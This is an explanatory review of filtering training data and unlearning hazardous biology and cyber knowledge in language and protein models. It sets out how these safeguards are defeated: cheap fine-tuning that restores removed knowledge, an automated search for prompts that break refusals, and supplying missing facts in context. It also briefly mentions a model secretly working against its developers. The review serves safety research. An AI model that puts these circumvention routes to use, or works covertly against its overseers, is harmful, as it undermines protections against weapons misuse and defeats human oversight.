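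Deleting the reserved weights is no more permanent than filtering. After the deletion, the Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with a normal model. Filtered models needed 85 million or 92 million, depending on how much related material the filter had removed. Reserving weights handles bad labels better than filtering does, which matters most for a subject that is hard to define.

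*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) uses a similar method to train one model with small, removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. The developer could then run the virology module for a vetted laboratory and leave it out for everyone else. Roger suggested something close to this in 2024.

Roland and colleagues used one training run instead of the five that separate filtered models would have required. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had almost the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. They also tried to restore the missing subjects by fine-tuning, but used only about half a million tokens. They expect that someone with much more data or computing power could recover at least part of the removed knowledge.

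### Training against a subject

Filtering leaves a model ignorant of a subject but doesn't stop it from learning that subject later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) try to make later learning harder. They remove the most medical fifth of a web dataset and train on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting medical text.

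They then fine-tuned each model on medical research papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 390,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 2.09 million |

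At the largest size, DETER required about 20 times as much fine-tuning as document filtering, and its advantage grew with each increase in model size. General ability changed little, although the models became somewhat worse at biology. But the 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning that DETER required are only 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens. An attacker who can download the model would find fine-tuning on 2 million tokens barely harder than fine-tuning on 100,000.

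The low figures for filtering also raise doubts about the test. A hundred thousand tokens is about as much text as a novel, which is far too little to teach a model all the medicine it missed. The unfiltered model had trained on web pages rather than research papers, so the filtered one could probably catch up largely by getting used to how research papers are written. Glarou and Jaggi also tested the models on medical exam questions. DETER stayed ahead of document filtering throughout the fine-tuning on those questions but ended up level with token filtering, so part of DETER's apparent advantage may disappear when the test is closer to medical knowledge.

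### Protein models that relearned viruses

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has tested filtering on protein language models, which train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, rather than on words. These models learn something about which changes a protein can tolerate by learning to fill in hidden amino acids. Scientists use them to design medicines and enzymes, but someone could also misuse them to design a more dangerous virus, and most are open-weight.

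Developers already filter the training data of some biological models. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi from the DNA it was trained on. Scale, an AI company that studied such models with several universities, warns that harmful knowledge may persist inside them and that common techniques can recover it. Nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the filtering achieved.

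Maiwald and colleagues, working with AISI, made that comparison for protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and anything closely resembling them, and a narrower one removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. They had each model rank mutations by their predicted effect on a protein, and compared the rankings with laboratory results. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.

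Going from the smallest model to the largest improved this score as follows:

| | Unfiltered | Filtered, no viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Other proteins | +0.232 | +0.231 |

So the filter barely affected other proteins but removed almost two-thirds of the model's improvement on viruses. Most of that loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, on which the unfiltered models performed best. For two other virus families, the filter hardly changed the ranking of mutations.

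The remaining 0.071 matters for rediscovery because those models had seen no viral proteins, yet the larger ones still did better on them. Some of what holds for other proteins evidently holds for viral ones too. When the researchers fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed, its score on viruses rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed only 33%. The unfiltered model also improved and stayed ahead, so general knowledge made up for only part of the missing data.

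Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost capability. This cost a few cents in computing for the smallest models, about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters, and between $47 and $79 for the largest. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls filtering effective and selective, "but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Maiwald and colleagues think the cost of fine-tuning, which rose with model size, could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

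### Why filtering looked durable in one study and not in another

It is tempting to conclude that language models keep their gaps and protein models don't. The language-model studies disagree among themselves, though, and they didn't all measure the same thing:

| Study | Withheld subject | Fine-tuning on that subject | Did the filtered model catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 0.1 million tokens | Yes |
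| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 85–92 million tokens | Yes |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Biology close to weapons | 305 million tokens | No |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | up to 1.4 billion amino acids | Yes |

The protein models were fine-tuned the most. If the *Deep Ignorance* models had been fine-tuned for four times as long, they might have caught up too. The two attacks cost similar amounts, roughly $50 and $80.

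The quality of the material probably mattered too. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned on the removed viral sequences, which are in public databases, neatly labelled and almost complete. *Deep Ignorance* used 24,453 papers, while its filter had removed over 8% of a 500-billion-token dataset. Much of that text was harmless, but some of it must have explained or repeated what the papers assume their readers know.

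The tests also measure different kinds of learning. A protein model can improve on a whole family of viruses by learning patterns its members share. An exam question may depend on one fact that appears in only a few papers, and a model can train on many other papers without learning it. For the same reason, a language model that has caught up at predicting medical text may still be behind at answering medical questions.

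These differences suggest that fine-tuning takes little compute in every case, and that how much capability it restores depends on how much suitable data is available. In the protein study, removing only some viral families from the training data generally made the models worse on those families and not on others, so data about one virus was a poor substitute for data about another. Restricting access to the most sensitive data could therefore keep filtering effective for longer, at least for data that isn't already public.

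Kyle O'Brien, who co-led the 2025 study, has become less optimistic about filtering. O'Brien (2026) worries that the paper gave a "too rosy" picture, because attackers can fine-tune an open-weight model on relevant data or put the information in its context. In 2025 he thought this mattered less, since a person who had the data could read it without the model's help. He changed his mind after working with AI agents that speed up his research enormously, even though he already knows how to program. On this view, a model that has to look up its facts can still be dangerous if it is good at using them.

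### Small models, stand-in subjects and little reasoning

Most of these experiments sensibly use a harmless subject in place of a dangerous one. But Glarou and Jaggi used medicine, an enormous field, and removed a fifth of their dataset to keep it out. Knowledge specific to biological weapons is a much smaller body of material, closely related to subjects that a developer wants to keep. Such a small gap may be easier for a model to fill, so results for medicine could overstate how well filtering would work against a real threat.

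Multiple-choice tests are an uncertain measure of dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* describes an experiment in which some models were trained on deliberately false documents about hazardous biology. The researchers expected scores to fall further, but fine-tuning on the false documents often raised them. The researchers suspect that the models became familiar enough with biological language to guess better. A higher score after fine-tuning on real papers therefore doesn't prove that a model has regained dangerous knowledge. The tests are also weak evidence of whether a model could help someone through a long project.

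The models were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters in the published experiments that gave a size. Three teams found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as both get larger, which is encouraging for filtering. Maiwald and colleagues explain that the unfiltered models improve faster. But a filtered model can also get better at the missing subject, as the protein models did, and its actual ability matters more for safety than the gap.

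The largest gap in the evidence concerns reasoning. When the *Deep Ignorance* results first appeared, a reader objected that a model might still work out dangerous methods from the general physics and chemistry it had kept, especially if the user described the desired effect instead of naming the weapon. The experiment couldn't test this, because its models answered each question in a single turn and had not been trained to follow instructions, let alone to solve long problems. The other language models here were mostly smaller, and none of the main comparisons used models trained with the kind of reinforcement learning that made DeepSeek-R1 good at mathematics.

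These studies measure how much performance falls when a developer withholds knowledge from a weak reasoner. A strong reasoner might lose less. The *Deep Ignorance* models are public, so other researchers could give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same training in reasoning and see whether the performance gap between them shrinks. However, neither model would become a strong reasoner by current standards.

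Of the two Qwen models in Zhao and colleagues' study, the one built to reason at length recovered more of the forgotten algorithms without hints. But both models could test their programs immediately, which is harder to do in virology, so extra reasoning would probably help less there.

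## Removing knowledge after training

A developer may find out only after training that a filter missed something, or that material nobody had worried about is dangerous. The most reliable fix is to retrain the model without that material, but the developer must then find every relevant document and pay for the whole training run again. Unlearning is meant to be a cheaper alternative, in which the developer briefly adjusts the finished model's weights using a small sample of what it should forget.

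The idea of removing knowledge from a trained model comes largely from privacy law. Since 2018, European Union rules have given people a broad right to have companies delete their personal data. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that one model may draw on the data of many thousands of people. If each of them asked for deletion, the company might have to retrain the model repeatedly.

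Unlearning could also help measure how much a model depends on inherited knowledge. The filtering experiments used weak reasoners, partly because training a frontier model twice is so expensive. Unlearning could instead remove knowledge from an existing strong reasoner. But a drop in the model's performance would measure that dependence only if the knowledge was actually removed.

### Deleting a fact or hiding it

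A model's weights don store each fact as a separate entry that a developer could find and erase. Bogen and colleagues therefore separate two goals that are often both called "unlearning". Removal means that the material no longer influences the weights, and the standard way to guarantee this is to train a new model without it. Suppression means that the model becomes less likely to produce certain content, even if the material still influences its weights. Most unlearning methods for language models aim at suppression.

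Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the year had been 1949, a model trained on the news and encyclopedias of that world would have had slightly different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact if nobody could tell from the final weights which of the two years was the true one. In symbols:

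I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here Y is the true answer, θ the trained weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could guess. A model that has forgotten the year can still work out that the organization is less than a million years old.

Suppressing dangerous knowledge may be enough against someone who can only type questions, but it gives much less protection against someone who can download the weights and change them.

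### Forgetting one thing and keeping the rest

Training adjusts a model's weights to make a number, the loss, as small as possible. Most unlearning methods use a loss with two parts:

total loss = forgetting term + α × preserving term

The forgetting term falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted material, and the preserving term stays low if the model remains good at everything else. The developer chooses α, and a small value allows thorough forgetting but weakens other abilities. A large value protects those abilities but may leave the unwanted material only partly forgotten.

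The simplest method is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards. In pretraining, the loss at each word is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Gradient ascent changes the weights to make this number larger on the text to be forgotten. With a preserving term added, the method becomes gradient difference:

total loss = −(loss on text to forget) + α × (loss on text to keep)

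Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. If the model gives the right word a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69. At 1% the loss is 4.6 and at 0.01% it is 9.2, so gradient ascent can always raise the loss further by lowering the probability, long after the model has stopped producing the word. The model uses the same weights for unrelated subjects, so these continued changes can damage other abilities. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists "catastrophic collapse" among the method's drawbacks. The preserving term limits this damage, but only for abilities the model uses to predict the text to keep.

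### How RMU scrambles hazardous text

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced both the WMDP test and a method called representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. It works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer. Before unlearning starts, the developer picks a random direction, u, and a size, c, and keeps both fixed. The two terms are then:

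forgetting term = average of ‖new activations − c·u‖² over hazardous text

preserving term = average of ‖new activations − original activations‖² over harmless text

This example uses two numbers per activation, though real activations contain thousands. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A sentence about one virus might produce the activations (1, 2), and a sentence about another (3, 1). Their squared distances from the target are 61 and 58, and training reduces both by moving the activations towards (6, 8). As the activations for the two sentences approach the same point, later layers lose the information that distinguishes them. The numbers are also far larger than those layers normally receive, which makes them harder to process.

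Li and colleagues took their hazardous biology text from the papers the test questions were based on, and used Wikipedia articles as the harmless text. They had also collected harmless biology text, but RMU worked better when the hazardous and harmless texts had little in common, because closely related harmless text taught the model some of what it was supposed to forget.

The table gives their 2024 scores before and after RMU. Guessing scores 25%.

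| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Three earlier methods tried on Zephyr did much worse. The one that was best at removing biology knowledge still left the model at 43.8%, and it ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation. But RMU was less precise than it looks from the MMLU averages. Zephyr also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, the subjects a student or a defender would most want to ask about.

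The forgetting extended beyond the published questions. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release, and scores on these fell much as they did on the public test. In a small trial with one question from each field, an automated search for prompts that would get past Yi's refusals succeeded within 50 steps on the original model, while the unlearned model still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps.

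*The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the project, contrasted unlearning with training a model to refuse, and stated that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether". But RMU as Li and colleagues ran it changed the weights of only three neighbouring layers, so whatever the other layers stored was still there. Barez and colleagues cite a later analysis which found that much of RMU's effect came from noise that the model injects when it detects hazardous text. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reached a similar verdict.

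### Testing whether the facts are still there

A relearning test fine-tunes an unlearned model on a little related data and checks whether the missing knowledge comes back. The result can be hard to interpret, because a model that answers virology questions after being fine-tuned on virology may have recovered what it knew before or may have learned the subject again.

Deeb and Roger got around this with facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. Their test has four steps:

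1. Divide the facts at random into five groups of 157.
2. Apply unlearning to all five groups.
3. Fine-tune the model on four of the groups, 628 facts in all.
4. Test it on the fifth group, which it hasn't seen since the unlearning.

Learning when one treaty was signed can't tell a model when an unrelated earthquake happened. If the model does well on the fifth group, those facts must have been in its weights all along. Deeb and Roger express the result as a recovery rate:

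recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group ÷ original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning

The experiments mainly used Llama 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and tested RMU, gradient difference, and training on wrong answers. The facts came from historical dates, general academic questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The recovery rate was at least 88% for everything the model had learned in pretraining.

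The 88% figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 80% (an invented figure), a recovery rate of 88% would put the unlearned one at about 70%. It would have kept about 45 of the original's 55 points above the guessing level, or 82%. By either measure, the methods had hidden most of the facts rather than deleting them.

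Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. In one series of tests, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's score on the material it was supposed to keep fell to 25%. Fine-tuning the model on some of the dates it was meant to forget still brought back many of the others, so unlearning could damage the model's general usefulness without removing the facts it targeted.

Deeb and Roger also used fine-tuning to teach the model random birth years for invented people, then made it unlearn them. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years could score up to 31%, so little of this knowledge seems to have survived. Facts from pretraining are apparently harder to remove than facts added later, so experiments on invented biographies can make an unlearning method look better than it is.

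A low recovery rate wouldn't prove that the facts were gone. A removal method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering some wouldn't help recover the rest. The test also works only for facts that can't be inferred from one another. Nobody can divide programming into pieces like that, so the test can't show whether a model has lost the skill of finding software flaws.

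### Knowledge that comes back untaught

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes language models that recover forgotten material after fine-tuning on harmless text that contains none of it. A model that had never seen the material shouldn't be able to do this. According to *KUDA* (2026), the material can also return after fine-tuning on the text the model was supposed to keep, or after storing the weights with fewer digits, a routine way to save memory. A company could therefore undo its own safeguard by accident. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), reports an evaluation in which training on a handful of unrelated examples restored most of what RMU had suppressed. In that evaluation, unlearning was about as easy to reverse as training a model to refuse.

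Such results are hard to interpret in language models, since a model may infer an answer instead of remembering it. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues avoided this problem in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025) by using small programs that sort pictures into ten categories. They had the programs unlearn a tenth of the aeroplane pictures, choosing unusual ones. A program retrained without those pictures still recognised about half of them, because it had seen plenty of other aeroplanes. Successful unlearning should therefore reduce recognition of those pictures to about 50%, and several methods did so.

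The researchers then fine-tuned the programs on the remaining pictures only. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for many unlearning methods, but stayed at 50% for the retrained program. The unlearned programs must have kept traces of the specific pictures. General knowledge of aeroplanes can't explain the difference, because the retrained program had it too.

Models can also relearn whole categories they were made to forget. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), one unlearning method cut accuracy on most forgotten categories to zero or nearly zero, and relearning restored it to between 80% and 100%.

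Siddiqui and colleagues also found that the further unlearning had moved the weights from their original values, the less the program recovered. They designed methods that deliberately move the weights further, and these resisted relearning much better. Their programs are tiny compared with a language model, but the pattern fits RMU, which leaves most of the weights unchanged.

### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

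The most thorough way to discard the old weights is to start with new ones. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) do this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* by using distillation, which trains a new model (the student) to imitate an existing one (the teacher). At each point in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student to match those probabilities.

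The researchers first tested how much a model's outputs reveal about its weights. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost the same. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model in the same way.

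All three models now behaved alike. When fine-tuned on Korean, the formerly bilingual model quickly picked the language up again, while the student that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the model that had never seen Korean. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the models kept addition and subtraction but lost multiplication and division. A test like WMDP, which scores only answers, couldn't have distinguished the formerly bilingual model from the other two.

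A real developer has no English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Students resisted relearning less well when unlearning had worked poorly on their teacher. In arithmetic, RMU left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on the problems it should have kept and 6.8% on those it should have lost. Another method, which trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens, left its teacher with 80% and 1.3% on the same two measures, and its student resisted relearning better.

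Training a student from nothing is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

This α is separate from the one in the unlearning loss. At α = 0 the weights don't change, and when α and β are both 1, nothing remains of the original weights. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. The damaged model then learns to imitate the undamaged one. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60–80% as much computing. The method also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

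That saving applies only to a developer who has already trained the model. *Deep Ignorance* filtered its data before training for 0.8% more computing, so filtering is a far better choice for anyone who knows in advance what to withhold. The case for distillation is strongest when a company already plans to do it. Developers routinely distil large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and applying unlearning to the large model first would add little to the cost.

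The evidence is weaker for hazardous knowledge than for Korean. Lee and colleagues applied the damage-and-repair method to Gemma-2-2B, Google's 2-billion-parameter model, and tested it on WMDP. The model relearned more slowly, but its MMLU score dropped by about 4.9%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, using text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data. They may be right, but Korean was also an easier target. It made up half of the first model's training data and had little to do with the other half, whereas the knowledge behind a biological weapon is a small part of biology.

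*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal essay by one of the researchers, argues that it may be impossible to make unlearning hard to reverse without using a lot of compute. Networks learn weights that help with prediction, and the same weights end up supporting many abilities. On this view, removing one ability means rebuilding much of the network's structure.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives some reason to keep looking for unlearning methods that last. It reports that existing methods separate hazardous from harmless text mainly along the few directions in which a model's activations vary most, and that fine-tuning easily reverses those changes. Its own method also separates them along directions in which activations vary less, where the changes mostly last. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, accuracy after relearning was markedly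 lower than with other methods. Such results need testing by people trying to break the method. When Deeb and Roger tested an earlier method designed to resist fine-tuning, they recovered the hidden facts by trying a wider range of training settings.

### Deciding what to remove

Even if deletion worked perfectly, developers would still have to decide what to delete. Much dangerous knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both harmful and legitimate uses. Barez and colleagues add that a capability is more than a collection of facts. A model may combine harmless knowledge into something harmful. For instance, it may work out how to exploit a software flaw from ordinary programming concepts, which would remain even if the exploit itself were deleted.

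Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures whose owners had licensed them for reuse. Its training data left out every official image of Mickey Mouse, yet it can draw a recognisable Mickey because some of the licensed pictures were people's own photographs, including holiday snaps from Disney World. Removing every mouse, cartoon and holiday photograph might have prevented this, but it would also have removed a great deal that nobody objected to.

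Training text also mixes knowledge a developer wants to remove with knowledge it wants to keep. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models facts about fictional people and then tried to remove some of those facts. Removal was much harder when the unwanted facts had appeared in the same passages as facts the model should keep, and easier when each fact had its own sentence or when whole passages had to be removed. A paper on a dangerous virus resembles the harder case because it usually discusses hazardous detail alongside safe handling and ordinary cell biology. But Wu and colleagues taught their facts by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that pretrained knowledge may behave differently.

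Removing knowledge can also weaken other safeguards. A model without knowledge of a type of software flaw may write code that contains it and fail to detect it in other people's code. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter on a model's answers has to recognise forbidden content to block it, so some part of the system must keep the knowledge. A developer can put that knowledge in a separate classifier that users can't question.

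These objections apply to filtering as much as to unlearning, and they are stronger for some fields than for others. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model might replace a deleted chemical procedure with another that is harder to detect, but they report no experiment testing this. In Zhao and colleagues' study, small models did recover some forgotten algorithms, but those models could run their programs and see what failed. That result doesn't establish how far a model could rebuild a missing part of virology, and neither does the dual-use argument alone.

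### Unlearning as one layer of protection

Li and colleagues proposed unlearning as a partial defence. To handle the dual-use problem, they propose running two versions of a model. The public gets the unlearned version, and approved users such as virologists and security professionals get the original. The company has to check who those users are, but it doesn't have to find a single limit on the model's knowledge that suits everyone.

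Li and colleagues also set relearning aside for models that stay on a company's servers, because outsiders can't alter those weights directly. If the company lets customers fine-tune a model through its own service, it can apply unlearning again before the customized version goes live. This is a reasonable answer for hosted models, as long as the company repeats the unlearning and tests the result. It doesn't help with open-weight models, a problem Li and colleagues left to later work.

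Suppression may be enough for some threats. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* accepts that a cheap method can be worth using when nobody is likely to make a determined attack on the weights. The essay treats safety as several imperfect layers. Its author shares Roger's hope that a model secretly working against its developers would be easier to catch if it first had to work out missing information, such as where safety researchers hold their discussions. For this purpose, however, the author wants the information robustly removed, not just suppressed.

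Barez and colleagues see privacy as the most promising use of unlearning, because a request to forget one person's records specifies what to remove. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever fully satisfy the law, but accept that it may offer "limited benefits". They advise judges and policymakers to ask for reasonable effort and expect imperfect results.

One such benefit, for a hosted model with dangerous knowledge, is that getting past its refusals no longer leads straight to a fluent answer. The attacker also has to recover the knowledge without changing the weights, or put the missing information into the prompt.

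## Whether withheld knowledge returns through documents and search

Filtering and unlearning leave a gap in the knowledge stored in a model's weights, but the gap limits the model only if the same knowledge can't return through its context. A user can sometimes supply the missing information just by attaching a document to a prompt. A model working as an agent, taking many steps towards a goal with tools such as a web browser, may be able to find the document on its own.

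### Supplying the missing idea

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect removal can't guarantee that a model is unable to use the forbidden knowledge. Their example is a model that understands a few simple features, such as stripes and tails, and combines them into three concepts:

- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
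- A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

A developer who doesn't want the model to discuss tigers removes that concept completely. The model still knows what cats are, and it needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras. So a user can make up a word, define it as a big, striped cat, and ask questions about it. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning and express it roughly as

M(x) ≈ M′(prompt + x)

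where x is a question about the forbidden subject, M is the original model and M′ is the model without the knowledge. A better unlearning method wouldn't help. The best it could produce is a model that had never encountered tigers, and the user could explain tigers to that model too. The developer could also remove stripes, but then the model would no longer understand zebras.

Their more serious example is a model that has never seen the word "bomb" but knows a lot of chemistry. If a user describes a substance with the right properties, the model might work out the rest.

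This is an argument rather than an experiment, and the two examples differ in how much the user has to contribute. In the tiger example, the user must already know what a tiger is to define it. In the chemistry example, the user supplies only a description, so success depends on how well the model reasons and how much chemistry it retains. The developer in that example also removes only the uses of one word, whereas a real filter can remove most of the writing on a subject. Shumailov and colleagues therefore show that removal can fail, but not how often it would. Web search strengthens their case because it can supply an idea missing from the model, if someone has published it, even when the user doesn't already know it.

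They conclude that developers also need to check a model's inputs and outputs while people use it. They acknowledge that this also has weaknesses, since a user can divide a forbidden task into questions that look harmless, and a refusal may show a malicious user which recipes are worth pursuing.

### How many related facts have to go

Sometimes nobody has to supply anything, because the facts a model has kept already imply the one it was meant to lose. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, say that a model has deeply unlearned a fact only if nobody could deduce the fact from what the model still knows. In symbols, a fact k has to satisfy

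k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K is everything the model knew, U is what the developer removed, R is a set of logical rules, and Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules.

Their own example involves an invented couple, Camila and Xavier, and a child, Wyatt. Adding a daughter, Nora, shows how quickly the facts to remove pile up. Suppose a model knows six things:

1. Camila's child is Wyatt. (This is the fact to remove.)
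2. Wyatt's mother is Camila.
3. Camila's husband is Xavier.
4. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
5. Nora's mother is Camila.
6. Wyatt's sister is Nora.

Removing only fact 1 doesn't remove the answer, because fact 2 states the same thing the other way round. Facts 3 and 4 together also imply it, as do facts 5 and 6, if the rules ignore stepfamilies and half-siblings. The developer therefore has to remove four of the six facts: 1 and 2, either 3 or 4, and either 5 or 6. If the developer removed only facts 1, 2 and 3, anyone could still get the answer through Nora, using facts 5 and 6.

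Wu and colleagues ran a larger version of this problem, with 100 invented people, 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts such as jobs and birthplaces, and 48 rules. They fine-tuned four language models on the facts, then tried four unlearning methods on 55 target facts, one at a time. For each attempt they measured two things:

- **Recall** is how much of a sufficient set of facts the method removed. Several sets may be sufficient, as in the example, so they used the one that the method came closest to removing.
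- **Accuracy** is the share of all other facts that the model kept.

The table shows the accuracy of the best method for each model when recall was at least 80%.

| Model | Parameters | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 62% |
| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | 66% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 77% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 74% |

Removing most of the support for a single fact made even the best of these models forget nearly a quarter of everything else it had learned about these people. 80% recall still isn't success, because anything below 100% leaves a way to deduce the target. Some targets required removing more than ten facts. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little damage, so it would have looked successful on a test that covered only the target.

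With gradient ascent, the two Llama models kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships. They lost the most knowledge in areas close to the target, which in biology would be the subjects that legitimate researchers use most.

Wu and colleagues checked which facts each model kept and then applied the deduction rules themselves, so they didn't test whether the models could make the deductions. The models had also learned these facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that facts learned in pretraining are harder to remove.

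A family tree is close to the worst case for a developer, because most relationships follow from several others. Elsewhere, the connections are looser. *Do LLMs Really Forget* (2025) describes a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Meteorites form craters too, so these facts make it likely, but not certain, that Mount Fuji is a volcano. Nobody has a complete list of such connections for virology, so a developer can't calculate exactly what to remove. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tries to find the connections by working backwards from the target to the facts that support it, and then breaks selected links.

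### Giving a filtered model the answer

*Deep Ignorance* directly tested whether a filtered model can use information it reads. The team took 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers that its filter had targeted and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. Experts were supposed to know the answers without help, while non-experts were supposed to find the questions hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model answered the questions twice, once from memory and once with the abstract in the prompt.

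When answering from memory, the filtered models did little better than guessing, but they scored almost as well as the unfiltered model when given the abstract. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the small remaining gap may be because models do best when they combine what they read with what they already know.

The team then added circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text, much as RMU does. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering the biology questions even when they were given the answer. They were also harder to attack than models with filtering alone, whether the attacker put 16 solved examples in the prompt or interfered with the activations directly.

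However, in models that relied on circuit breaking alone, fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text soon restored the suppressed knowledge. Filtering withstood fine-tuning fairly well but, unlike circuit breaking, did not stop models from using hazardous information in documents they were given. No combination of them held when the team fine-tuned models on the hazardous papers and then also supplied the abstracts, so an attacker who can change the weights can defeat both defences.

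The reading task was very easy, though. Every abstract contained the answer, and the team compares the setup to a search engine that always returns the right page, with nothing misleading or contradictory. Answering a question about a paragraph is also much easier than planning a project from dozens of papers. But the models were small and weren't trained in long reasoning, and current models are much better at combining sources.

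### Why reading may not replace knowing

Some dangerous knowledge isn't public, including classified work and many practical details that nobody has published, but this is a weak defence of filtering. Developers collect much of their training data from the web, so a lot of what a filter removes was public when they collected it, and a search engine can probably still find it. The defence is stronger for material that a developer licensed privately or that a website has since taken down.

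Finding and judging sources also takes skill. A person who doesn't know a subject may not know which terms to search for or which of two conflicting papers to trust, and a model with the same gap could have the same trouble. The beginners in Active Site's trial all had the internet, yet few completed the core laboratory tasks, and many of those who also had AI followed plans that couldn't have worked. But the need for skill offers less protection as models improve, because a good agent can read many sources, notice where they disagree and search again.

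Reading documents is also slower for a model than recalling what it learned in training. The 24,453 papers that *Deep Ignorance* used for fine-tuning contain roughly 150 million tokens, so a model with a million-token context could hold about 160 of them at a time, less than 1%. A model that learned the subject in pretraining can draw on all of it at once, including connections between papers that nobody would think to look up together. For a narrow question, though, three relevant papers may be enough, and an agent can keep notes as it reads.

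*Deep Ignorance* says in a footnote that a person who can search the web doesn't need a model to do it, so a model that only looks things up adds little. O'Brien no longer finds this reassuring, and predicts that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but will stop working as models become more capable. O'Brien wants open-weight developers to work on models that can neither learn the dangerous subject nor reason about it in context, but thinks this will take new science rather than larger versions of known methods.

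### Where the model runs

The remaining reply is that a company can refuse or record a search, which is possible only if the company runs the model.

| | How missing knowledge can return | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Hosted model with search** | Search results and documents from the user | Refuse requests, block sources, keep logs, close accounts |
| **Open-weight model, offline** | Documents the user has saved, or fine-tuning | Nothing once the user has the weights |
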